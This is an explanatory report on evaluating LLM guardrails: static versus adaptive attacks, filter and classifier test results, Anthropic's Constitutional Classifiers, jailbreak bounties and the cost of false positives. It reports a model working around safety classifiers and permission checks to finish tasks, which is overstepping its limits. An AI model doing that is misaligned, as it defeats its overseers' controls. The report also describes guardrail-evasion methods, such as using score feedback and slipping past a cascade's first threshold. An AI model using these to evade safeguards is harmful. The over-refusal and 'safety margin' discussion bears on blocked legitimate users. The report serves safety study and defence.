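The tests of RigorLLM were static, like most guardrail tests, because none of the attacks targeted RigorLLM itself. A static test estimates how often a guardrail catches attacks like those in the test set. It provides little evidence of how the guardrail would do in the worst case, against the best attack anyone can find.

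Suppose a guardrail catches 99% of the attacks in a static test. If an attacker made 100 independent attempts at the same request, the chance of at least one getting through would be $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%. With 800 attempts it would be over 99.9%. Real attempts are not independent, and a guardrail may block every version of some requests. But attackers learn from their failures, so later attempts should be better than the first.

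*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should test defences with adaptive attacks. A decade earlier, variants of known attacks also regularly broke image classifier defences published at top conferences. Even when a defence withstands a strong adaptive attack, the result cannot prove that it is robust.

One of their measurements shows how uninformative a static test can be. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office tasks with tools such as email and encounters text planted to make it do something else. AgentDojo's ready-made attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, a 2025 OpenAI model, even without a guardrail, but an adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time. Even a guardrail that never flagged anything would therefore have had a perfect score on the static test with this model.

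### What the attacker may know

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model, and the same levels apply to a guardrail:

- With white-box access, the attacker has the weights, can watch the internal activity and can compute gradients.
- With access to scores, the attacker can submit any text and see the resulting probabilities.
- With access to outputs only, the attacker sees the final text or label.

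Harm scores help attackers because they show progress. If a change to a blocked prompt lowers its score from 0.95 to 0.80, the attacker knows that the change helped. An attacker who sees only verdicts gets "unsafe" both times and learns much less.

How much access an attacker realistically has to a guardrail depends on the product. Anyone can download Llama Guard, so a company that uses it unchanged gives attackers white-box access to its guardrail. OpenAI's moderation service returns scores to developers. A chatbot's users normally see only a refusal, and may not know whether it came from the guardrail or the target model.

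Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the design of the defence and has plenty of computing power. This assumption is usual in computer security because it lets a test measure the strength of the defence rather than the limits of a particular attacker. They would not call a defence secure if a cluster of chips could break it in a day. A company worried mainly about casual misuse might reasonably accept a weaker standard.

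### Twelve defences under attack

Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Four are filters, which are guardrails in the sense used here. The others add protective text to the prompt, train the target model on known attacks, or rely on keeping a secret from the attacker. For each defence, the researchers chose the methods they expected to work best, from automated search to human attackers. More than 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

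The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand because automatic judges can be fooled too.

Three of the filters are small classifiers: Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and PIGuard. The fourth, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary. The automated search received each filter's verdict and confidence score after every attempt. The table gives the success rates of AgentDojo's ready-made attack and the adaptive search against two target models.

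| Filter | Gemini 2.5 Pro, ready-made | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, ready-made | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |

An attack success rate with a filter means little without the rate for the same model unfiltered. With Gemini, PIGuard stopped 29% of attacks and the other filters stopped 6% to 10%. With GPT-5 Mini, PromptGuard made no difference, and attacks succeeded slightly more often with Protect AI than without it. The researchers left out tasks that Protect AI's false alarms had made impossible for the attacker, which may explain the increase. The test had only 80 cases, so differences of a few percentage points could be due to chance.

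PIGuard resisted some attacks, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks Gemini completed from 74% with no filter to 39%. Protect AI's detector reduced it just as much and stopped far fewer attacks. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would keep their limited resistance if tuned to an acceptable false positive rate.

The filters did make attackers work harder. Against Gemini, the median successful search took 13 queries without a filter and between 21 and 46 with one. These medians understate the effort because they exclude searches that didn't succeed within the 800-query limit. Even so, a program can easily send 46 queries.

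The human results cover only PromptGuard and Protect AI, with one pair of tasks for each. Participants could watch what the agent did, but nobody told them that a filter might be present. They often did better with a filter than without. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 24% of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard and 9% without it. A filter can hardly help an attacker, so the difference probably reflects who attempted each challenge and how hard they tried. These rates can't be used to measure what a filter adds, but people did get past the filters without seeing their scores.

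People also did better than the automated search. Across the 29 combinations of defence and target model that both attempted, at least one participant succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69%. The comparison favours the people, since up to several hundred of them attempted each combination and the search had a single run. The best participant who attempted all 29 succeeded on 75%.

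Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth having because they are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. But even against the ready-made attack, the benefit depended on the filter. PIGuard reduced the attack's success rate from 30% to zero against Gemini and from 35% to 1% against Llama 3.3. Protect AI halved the rate against Gemini but hardly changed it against Llama. PromptGuard and Model Armor made almost no difference for either model.

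### From injection filters to guard models

These results apply only indirectly to guard models such as Llama Guard. The four filters had to detect prompt injections, which are probably harder to detect than harmful requests. A planted instruction to send an email is harmless in most contexts, and a filter that receives only the text cannot determine that the user never asked for it. A request for a weapon recipe, by contrast, is harmful wherever it appears. Guard models are also much larger than the three small classifiers and may be better at recognizing disguised requests.

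Guard models are neural networks too, so Nasr and colleagues expect them to share the weaknesses of other neural networks. Earlier work on images showed that an attacker can fool both a classifier and its detector with the same input.

*Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models with five existing jailbreak methods. WildGuard caught at least 98% of the prompts from four of the methods. It caught only 55% from the fifth, in which a language model keeps revising the request based on the target model's replies. Llama Guard 4 caught 30% of those revised prompts.

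These attacks targeted chat models, not guard models, so these figures are also static results. An attacker who tuned prompts against WildGuard itself would probably do better. Anyone can download WildGuard, so that attacker could have white-box access.

The researchers' own guardrail, LADE, caught 78% of the revised prompts. Like RigorLLM, it uses nearest neighbours. For each prompt, it uses the probabilities that the target model assigns to possible first tokens of its reply, keeping only the 500 tokens that best separate harmful requests from harmless ones. LADE blocks the prompt if its average distance to the five nearest stored requests is small enough. The stored requests are all harmful and come from HEx-PHI, a dataset that RigorLLM also stores.

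Lee and colleagues' result suggests that comparing a prompt with its neighbours can still work after some rewriting, but it does not show how well LADE would hold up against an attacker who targeted it directly. RigorLLM could do better or worse on the same prompts. LADE's measurements depend on how the target model is about to begin its reply, which is what a jailbreak tries to change. RigorLLM uses Llama Guard's hidden states, so an attacker would have to change those instead.

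### A protective string that failed

Of the 12 defences, RPO (Robust Prompt Optimization) is the closest to RigorLLM. Its developers used an automated search to find a string meant to stop a model from complying with harmful requests, and optimised it against known and automatically generated attacks. RigorLLM's safe suffix comes from a similar search. Nasr and colleagues attacked RPO on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and succeeded 96% of the time with a gradient-based search and 98% with reinforcement learning. They measured no difference between the kinds of attack that worked with the string and those that worked without it.

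Data Sentinel, another of the 12, detects prompt injection. Its developers trained it with a minimax objective, which RigorLLM's safe suffix also uses, so that it would withstand the worst attack their procedure could find. The adaptive attack got past it in every case. A minimax objective protects only against the attacks that its inner search explores. For the safe suffix, those are adversarial strings, so the search doesn't cover requests rewritten in fluent prose.

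These results are a good reason to distrust the safe suffix on its own, but defeating the suffix would not be enough to defeat RigorLLM. RPO's only defence is a string given to the target model. RigorLLM gives its string to the guardrail instead, where it raised detection by at most 4 points in the static tests. Most of RigorLLM's protection came from kNN, which RPO lacks.

The protection kNN would give against an adaptive attacker depends on kNN's weight in the combined score. Suppose an attack lowers Llama Guard's harm score to 0.02, averaged over all versions of the prompt. With the preprint's 16 neighbours, a simple count of the harmful ones and a threshold of 0.5, the attack would also need to do the following:

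| Weight on kNN | Harmless neighbours needed, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| 0.23 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.87 | 7 |

With the lowest weight, fooling Llama Guard is enough. With equal weights, the attacker must also get one harmless neighbour, since $0.5 \times 15/16 + 0.5 \times 0.02 \approx 0.48$. Only the highest weight forces the attacker to move the prompt a long way in embedding space. Yuan and colleagues chose these three weights for different datasets, none of them with an adaptive attacker in mind.

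An attack also has to survive the paraphrases and summaries, and random rewording makes the attacker's feedback noisier. Neither effect is likely to stop someone who can repeat an attempt many times and average the results.

### R²-Guard and its copy

R²-Guard, from the same research group as RigorLLM, has been tested against something closer to an adaptive attack. It uses several existing classifiers, including Llama Guard and OpenAI's service, to score a prompt for separate categories of harm and for being unsafe overall (Kang and Li, 2024). Logical rules then adjust the overall score. Of the 52 rules listed in the conference version (Kang and Li, 2025), 35 connect a category to the verdict, such as "self-harm implies unsafe", and 17 connect categories to each other.

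R²-Guard considers every possible combination $\mu$ of true and false answers to the questions "is this self-harm?", "is this unsafe?" and so on. Each combination gets a weight:

$$F(\mu \mid x) = \prod_i q_i(\mu_i) \cdot \exp\Big(\sum_j w_j \, \mathbb{I}[\mu \text{ obeys rule } j]\Big)$$

Here $q_i(\mu_i)$ is the probability the classifiers assign to answer $\mu_i$ for prompt *x*, $w_j$ is the importance of rule *j*, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the combination obeys rule *j* and 0 otherwise. The final harm score is the total weight of the combinations in which "unsafe" is true, divided by the total weight of all combinations.

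Suppose there is one category, self-harm, and one rule, "self-harm implies unsafe", with an importance of 1. The classifiers give a prompt a probability of 0.45 for self-harm and 0.48 for unsafe, so a threshold of 0.5 on either probability would let it through.

| Self-harm | Unsafe | Probability from classifiers | Obeys the rule | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.286 | Yes | 0.777 |
| No | Yes | 0.264 | Yes | 0.718 |
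| Yes | No | 0.234 | No | 0.234 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.216 | Yes | 0.587 |

The two "unsafe" rows add up to 1.305 out of 2.316, a score of 0.56. The rule has combined two weak signs of harm into a score high enough for R²-Guard to block the prompt.

An adversarial string can fit the rules by lowering every score at once, because a prompt that belongs to no category automatically satisfies "self-harm implies unsafe". This weakens the case made by Kang and Li, who think the rules make attacks harder because a string has to lower the overall score and also leave category scores that fit the rules. If both scores in the example fell to 0.05, the rule would raise the result only to 0.052. The rise could be larger with dozens of categories, but it would still depend on the classifiers giving some sign of harm. Much of the protection must therefore come from the difficulty of fooling several classifiers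 with one string.

To simulate an attacker who cannot see inside R²-Guard, Kang and Li trained Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, to reproduce R²-Guard's verdicts on six datasets. They then searched for a suffix that fooled this copy and added it to requests from AdvBench. R²-Guard still caught 97.3% of the requests, while Llama Guard caught 61.2%. An ensemble that simply took the highest score from R²-Guard's classifiers caught 65.6%, which suggests that the rules helped.

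The attack results in the conference version probably describe an older version of the guardrail. The conference version lists five sources of classifiers, including two guard models called Aegis, one of which caught 85.7% of the same prompts. At the same threshold, an ensemble that takes the highest score from its members must catch at least as many prompts as any one of them. But the figures for both the ensemble and R²-Guard match those in the 2024 preprint, which used three classifiers and did not include Aegis.

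A real attacker might copy a guardrail, but this attacker was weak. A string tuned to the quirks of a small copy may have little effect on the original. The search also got no feedback from R²-Guard, whereas the search by Nasr and colleagues received a filter's score after every attempt. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient-based searches like this one unreliable against language models and generally recommend methods that work directly on the text. R²-Guard also did much worse against requests that language models had rewritten. The 97.3% shows that R²-Guard resists one transferred suffix, but this is far from showing that it holds up against an adaptive attacker.

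### SelfGrader's two grades

*SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to grade each prompt from 0 to 100, once for how malicious it is and once for how benign. For each score, the guardrail averages all the possible grades, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. This keeps information that would be lost by using only the grade the model would write. The instructions include graded examples to fix the scale. In the ordinary tests, 2.5% of jailbreaks got past SelfGrader with these examples and 70% without them.

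With $s^{+}$ for the average malicious grade and $s^{-}$ for the average benign one, the combined score is

$$s = 0.5 \, s^{+} + 0.5 \, (100 - s^{-})$$

SelfGrader blocks a prompt if *s* is above 50. A request with a malicious grade of 90 and a benign grade of 10 scores 90.

Zhang and colleagues ran a test they describe as adapted to the guardrail, in which an automated search looked for suffixes that would make the guardrail allow a prompt. None of the resulting prompts got past SelfGrader, while 47% got past Llama Guard. SelfGrader still allowed nearly all harmless prompts, with an average false positive rate of 1.9%. QGuard, another guardrail in the paper, let no attacks through in the main tests, but it flagged nearly all the harmless prompts.

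However, the search had a poorly chosen goal. It tried to make the grade "0" more likely, but "0" means safe on the malicious scale and unsafe on the benign scale. Suppose a suffix lowers the malicious grade in the example from 90 to 20, but also lowers the benign grade from 10 to 4. The combined score is then $0.5 \times 20 + 0.5 \times 96 = 58$, and SelfGrader still blocks the prompt. Using two opposite scales is a strength, because when a suffix favours the same number on both, its effects on the combined score partly cancel. But an attacker who knew the design would try to lower the combined score directly, which this search did not do.

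Zhang and colleagues also tried three attacks in which a language model revises its prompts based on feedback. These attacks succeeded about 40 percentage points less often with SelfGrader than with Llama Guard, and about 25 points less often than with GuardReasoner checking replies. They are a better test than the suffix search because they can change the whole prompt.

The models that wrote these attacks were old or fairly small, though. They were Vicuna-13B from 2023, GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-32B, whereas Nasr and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, at its maximum reasoning setting. The 200-query limit on one of the attacks on SelfGrader matters less, because the search by Nasr and colleagues usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

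SelfGrader has passed a harder test than RigorLLM did, but an easier one than the test most of the 12 defences failed. Zhang and colleagues warn that future attacks may target the grading instructions or the probabilities of the grades, and they recommend human review where the stakes are high. A more convincing test would use two kinds of attackers: a strong language model that sees SelfGrader's combined score after every attempt, and skilled people who know how the guardrail works. Anthropic has done something like the test with human attackers by offering outsiders rewards for beating its Constitutional Classifiers.

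## How much is gained by checking the prompt and the reply together?

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers checked the prompt and the reply separately, while their successors read both together. The newer guardrails take far less compute to run and are probably harder to get past. However, the evidence that they are harder to get past comes from only 21 successful attacks across four versions, and Anthropic also changed several other things between versions.

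### The separate checks of 2025

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) focused on universal jailbreaks, strategies that each work on most harmful questions in a domain. They reasoned that someone without expertise who wanted to build a chemical or biological weapon would need detailed answers to many questions and could not tell which answers were wrong. An attack that produces only one harmful answer is much less useful to that person.

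The "constitution" is a list of rules for what the guardrail should allow and block. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, allow explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model that had not been trained to refuse requests wrote prompts for each category, including the harmless ones, and then replies to those prompts. Anthropic made more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and by putting them into known jailbreak formats. It also added harmless texts from contractors. To cover a new danger, the company can write a new rule and generate new examples without waiting for people to collect and label real ones.

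One classifier checked the prompt. The other checked the reply as it was generated, estimating after each token whether the complete reply would be harmful.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got all ten answers in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. One report seemed to describe a success, but it resulted from a software fault that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output check had flagged the reply.

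The prototype refused far too many harmless prompts for everyday use. A later version had acceptable overhead, raising refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. In an automated test, it blocked over 95% of jailbreaks, while the target model alone blocked 14%. The thousands of hours of human attacks tested the prototype, not this later version.

### Reading the reply in context

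Further testing showed that attackers could disguise or split up harmful content to get it past classifiers that checked only the prompt or only the reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduced an exchange classifier, which scores the prompt first and then, as the target model writes, repeatedly scores the reply so far together with the prompt. Llama Guard could already check a finished reply along with its prompt in 2023, but the exchange classifier doesn't wait for the reply to finish. The exchange classifier needed no special training because the existing input classifier also worked well when given the reply.

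For the human tests, Cunningham and colleagues used eight questions about weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to at least six of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model gave. Attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in about 695,000 queries to the system with separate checks, and two in 226,000 queries to the one with the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find. One of the two for the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

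The exchange classifier was a larger language model than the older output check, which is why the new design cost 50% more to run. Some of the gain in this comparison may therefore have come from the better model rather than from reading the prompt and reply together. Testing the larger model on replies alone would have shown how much the prompt adds.

### Saving money with a cascade

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running a large classifier on all of them wastes computing. The next version used a cascade, in which a small classifier read every exchange and passed the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to a larger classifier for the decision. A false alarm from the small classifier uses a little extra computing but doesn't block anyone, so its threshold can be low.

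The small classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the large one. If the large one uses 1 unit, the cascade uses about $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$ units per exchange, and the small classifier accounts for 77% of that. Total compute fell by a factor of 5.4 compared with the first exchange classifier, but a newer and more efficient large classifier accounted for a factor of 3 by itself.

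Anthropic's final version replaces it with a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the target model's internal activity. As the target model processes token *t*, each of its layers produces a list of numbers. Joined together, these form one long list, $\psi_t$. The probe multiplies every number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability:

$$p_t = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

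*W* contains the weights and *b* is a constant. For example, if the list were 2 and −1, the weights 1.5 and 0.5, and the constant −3, the total would be −0.5 and the probability would be 0.38.

The target model computes these numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

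Training the probe is harder than running it because each label covers a whole exchange, and the first half of a harmful exchange may be innocent. A probe that learned to flag innocent openings would interrupt many ordinary users, so Cunningham and colleagues made two adjustments.

The first averages the totals over 16 consecutive tokens. If 15 tokens have a total of −2 and one has a total of 8, the average is −1.4 and the probability is 0.20, so one odd token cannot stop a reply. (In use, the software keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, which takes less memory.)

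The second changes how much each position counts in training. With $\bar{z}_t$ for the averaged total at position *t*, the weight is

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high totals. In a harmful exchange with a total of −2 at an innocent position and 2 at a harmful one, the innocent position gets 2% of the weight and the harmful one 98%. The probe can then score the opening as harmless with hardly any penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same formula gives most of the weight to the worst false alarm.

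On about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier human attacks, the probe did nearly as well as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. Combining the two worked much better than using either alone, because they tended to make different mistakes. One possible reason is that a disguised request must still make sense to the target model, so the model's internal activity may reveal the subject even when a separate classifier misses it.

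### The final version

The version that Anthropic tested to protect Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as follows:

1. The probe scores the exchange continuously while the target model writes.
2. If the score passes a low threshold, the software sends the exchange to the Haiku classifier.
3. The software combines the two scores and blocks the exchange if the result is too high.

The combined score is

$$z_{final} = 0.55 \, z_{probe} + 0.45 \, z_{classifier}$$

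These are raw scores, not yet converted to probabilities. If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −1, the result is 1.2, or a probability of 0.77. RigorLLM instead adds probabilities, which stay between 0 and 1. Raw scores are unbounded, so a score far from zero can outweigh an opposing score near zero, even when the stronger score is wrong.

Step 2 is a weak point in the design because an attack that keeps the probe's score below the first threshold never reaches the classifier, even if the classifier would easily catch it. Anthropic limits this risk by setting the first threshold low. The probe sent about 5.5% of real traffic to the classifier, and the full system would have refused roughly one in 110 of those queries.

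| Version | Computing cost (separate checks = 100) | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate checks | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

If the separate checks added about 24% to the compute needed to run the target model, as they did in 2025, the final version would add less than 1%.

Refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% with Cunningham and colleagues' rebuilt version of the separate checks to 0.05% with their final system. They compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, which makes the fall look much larger. Both intermediate versions refused less often than the final one. The 0.05% comes from a month of real traffic that the guardrail scored without blocking anything. It includes refusals of harmful requests, so fewer than one query in 2,000 would have been a false alarm.

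### Are the newer versions harder to beat?

Attackers made about 198,000 attempts on the final version, over an estimated 1,736 hours, and found one high-risk vulnerability. None of their attacks got the model to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that this version is the most robust of the four.

A single success could easily have been none, or three. If successes occur independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. When $\lambda$ successes are expected, the probability of exactly *k* is

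$$P(k) = \frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}$$

A 95% interval for the final version's expected number of successes, $\lambda$, runs from 0.025 to 5.57. At $\lambda = 0.025$, the chance of seeing at least one success is 2.5%, and at $\lambda = 5.57$, the chance of seeing one or none is also 2.5%. Dividing the endpoints by the number of queries gives an interval for the success rate, and the same method works for the other versions.

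| Version | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0–32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1–32.0 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9–20.5 |
| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1–28.1 |

The intervals are so wide that the ranking is uncertain. The final version could be many times harder to beat than the separate checks, or somewhat easier.

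Overlapping intervals don't rule out a difference, so it helps to compare versions directly. The exchange classifier and the separate checks had 15 vulnerabilities between them, and the exchange classifier received a quarter of their combined queries. If the two were equally easy to beat, the exchange classifier would have two or fewer of the 15 by chance about 25% of the time. The same figure for the final version and the separate checks is 15%.

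The case is stronger for the three newer versions combined, which all read the prompt and reply together. They had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than separate checks, a result at least this favourable to them would occur about 4.5% of the time. This is moderate evidence that the newer versions are better, but it doesn't show which of the three is best.

Even these calculations are too generous, because the attempts were not independent. Many were probably small variations on one idea, since the final test averaged about half a minute per attempt. A person who finds a good idea may also turn it into several successful attacks.

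The tests differed in other ways too. The four versions protected three different target models. For the last two versions, Anthropic replaced half of the questions, showed attackers sample questions with their marking schemes, and raised the top reward to $35,000. It also cut the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions, so an attacker with a method that worked on six questions would have had less reason to report it. That could have lowered the later counts, while the higher top reward and the sample questions could have raised them.

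Who the attacker is probably matters more than any of this. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) later reported an attack that got past Anthropic's deployed exchange classifier on at least 92% of 25 harmful biology prompts, with little loss in the quality of the target model's answers.

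### From weapons to hacking

These versions screen for one narrow group of harms, whereas RigorLLM moderates harmful prompts in general. The narrower task is easier because few ordinary conversations are close to topics like nerve agent production. A low refusal rate on real traffic therefore doesn't show that the same method would work for general moderation.

In June 2026, Anthropic extended the design to computer attacks, where harmful requests are harder to tell from legitimate ones because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, a probe screens all traffic, and a classifier then makes the decision using the probe's result. A flagged request usually goes to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the user still gets an answer.

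SecurityWeek reports that at least 95% of Fable 5 sessions never triggered this switch, so up to 5% did. That figure isn't directly comparable with 0.05% of queries because a session can contain many queries. If sessions averaged 20 queries, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of queries, five times the earlier rate. Fable 5's classifiers also cover biology and chemistry more generally, attempts to copy the model and work on building rival models, so the extra flags can't all be attributed to hacking.

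In a public bounty programme for safeguards like these, about 100,000 attempts over 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak and two that worked on a single task, according to SC Media. Testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute got further in less time. Within a few hours, they had a jailbreak that worked on single questions about hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get several steps of an attack from the model, but they couldn't reliably get a complete attack. The institute called these results interim and warned against using them to compare safeguards. Anthropic expects the classifiers to withstand top experts for several days, after which the company would have to fix whatever weaknesses the experts found.

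In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reported fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch and no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Because the model is better at hacking, Anthropic also gave it a wider "safety margin". In an earlier post, Anthropic explains that it blocks requests inside this margin even if they are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through.

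The same system card reports that Anthropic's internal monitoring caught rare cases in which Mythos 5.1, the version of the model with looser safeguards, worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish a user's task. Tests with human attackers don't cover this problem.

### Tests across companies

The tests described so far mostly compare Anthropic's guardrails with each other. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI ran the same attacks against four leading models, combining simple techniques that were already public. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports hundreds of reliable jailbreaks against the two weakest models and none against the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. However, someone later found a universal jailbreak that made GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure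 Is Broken*.

*Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan's public record of safety tests, measures how often a single attempt gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. In November 2026, the rate for chemical weapons was 1.4% with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% with Google's Gemini 4 Neon. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the models' safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

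Both tests measure all of a product's defenses at once, including the target model's own refusals. They show which products are hard to misuse, but not how much of the difference comes from a guardrail, let alone from reading the prompt and reply together. SecurityWeek describes a dispute in which the distinction between a model's refusals and its guardrails mattered. When a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic answered that its classifiers are separate from the model and keep working after someone has overcome the model's refusals. It also said that the outputs that did come from Fable 5 contained only public information.

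Probes that read a model's internal activity may become common. Kumari reports in *Explained* that OpenAI is developing such classifiers, which can interrupt a reply or stop the model from using a tool.

### How serious is a jailbreak?

Counting vulnerabilities gives every attack above the cut-off the same weight, whether it takes a specialist a month or a novice five minutes. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework to separate such cases, but only for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores, each from 0 to 3.

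| | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools | Close to the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs constant expert steering | A novice can use it with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense or special access | Anyone can look it up |

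The first two scores measure severity and the other two measure likelihood. Together they give a rating from low to critical, but capability gain limits how far the other scores can move it. A jailbreak that provides only what free tools already do is not rated as serious, even if anyone can use it.

The universal jailbreaks that outside experts found for the two-stage classifier concerned weapons, so the framework doesn't apply to them. If it did, they would presumably score high on scope and low on ease of discovery. The published counts don't show whether the single vulnerability in the final version is more or less dangerous than any of the 13 in the separate checks.

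"Existing tools" means those available at the time of rating. A similar draft that Anthropic published in July includes the same idea and illustrates it with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would now get the lowest rating, because every security scanner detects the flaw. Rating jailbreaks this way is sensible for deciding which to fix first. But ratings will fall as freely available models improve, even as more people become able to carry out attacks, so lower ratings over the years would not mean the world had become safer.

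The Forum is taking comments until December 21, 2026, and advises against relying on the framework before then.

### The release pause

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Amodei writes that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The six-week delay in Johnson's headline is a separate measure, which moves the early training of Anthropic's next model from November to January.

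Anthropic's pause in releasing advanced models fits the evidence on Constitutional Classifiers better than the low vulnerability counts might suggest. A guardrail that experts can beat in a few days may be acceptable for a model that is only slightly more helpful to attackers than what they can already get. Beating the same guardrail on a much more capable model could lead to far more damage, so the guardrail has to improve just to keep the risk constant. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic had kept releasing models, including updates to Fable and Mythos, until shortly before the announcement.

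## What do guardrails cost ordinary users?

Suppose a chatbot receives a million prompts, 1,000 of them harmful. A guardrail with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% flags 900 of the harmful prompts and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. It therefore blocks about 11 harmless prompts for each harmful one it stops.

With a false positive rate of 0.05%, about what Anthropic measured for its newest Constitutional Classifiers, the same guardrail would flag only 500 harmless prompts, and 64% of its flags would be correct. A better detection rate could not achieve this, because catching every harmful prompt would add only 100 correct flags to the first guardrail's 900 and leave its 9,990 false flags in place.

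The first guardrail looks far better on benchmarks. About 7% of ToxicChat's test prompts are toxic, according to *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison by Artificial Analysis in partnership with NVIDIA. At that rate, 87% of the guardrail's flags would be correct.

Suppose the developer raises the threshold, which cuts the false positive rate from 1% to 0.05% and the detection rate from 90% to 60%. The guardrail then blocks 9,490 fewer harmless prompts and misses 300 more harmful ones, or about 32 fewer wrongful blocks for each additional miss. The higher threshold is better only if a missed prompt does less damage than 32 wrongful blocks, which may be true of insults but is hardly true of instructions for making a weapon.

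Artificial Analysis similarly suggests that social platforms and creative tools should tolerate a few misses to avoid blocking harmless content, while clinical tools and child safety products should accept more false alarms. A miss is also less certain to do damage, because the target model may still refuse the harmful prompt, whereas a wrongly blocked user gets no answer.

### Who gets blocked by mistake?

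False positives affect some users more than others. Suppose one user in ten works on a sensitive subject such as toxicology or computer security, and the guardrail wrongly flags 9.1% of their prompts but only 0.1% of everyone else's. If all users write equally often, the overall false positive rate is 1%. If errors are also independent, a user in the first group who sends 20 prompts a day has an 85% chance of at least one wrongful block each day, compared with 2% for other users who send as many.

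Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that guardrails on several platforms commonly mistook programmers' code review requests for attacks. Guardrails also block people in crisis, which can harm them as well as waste their time.

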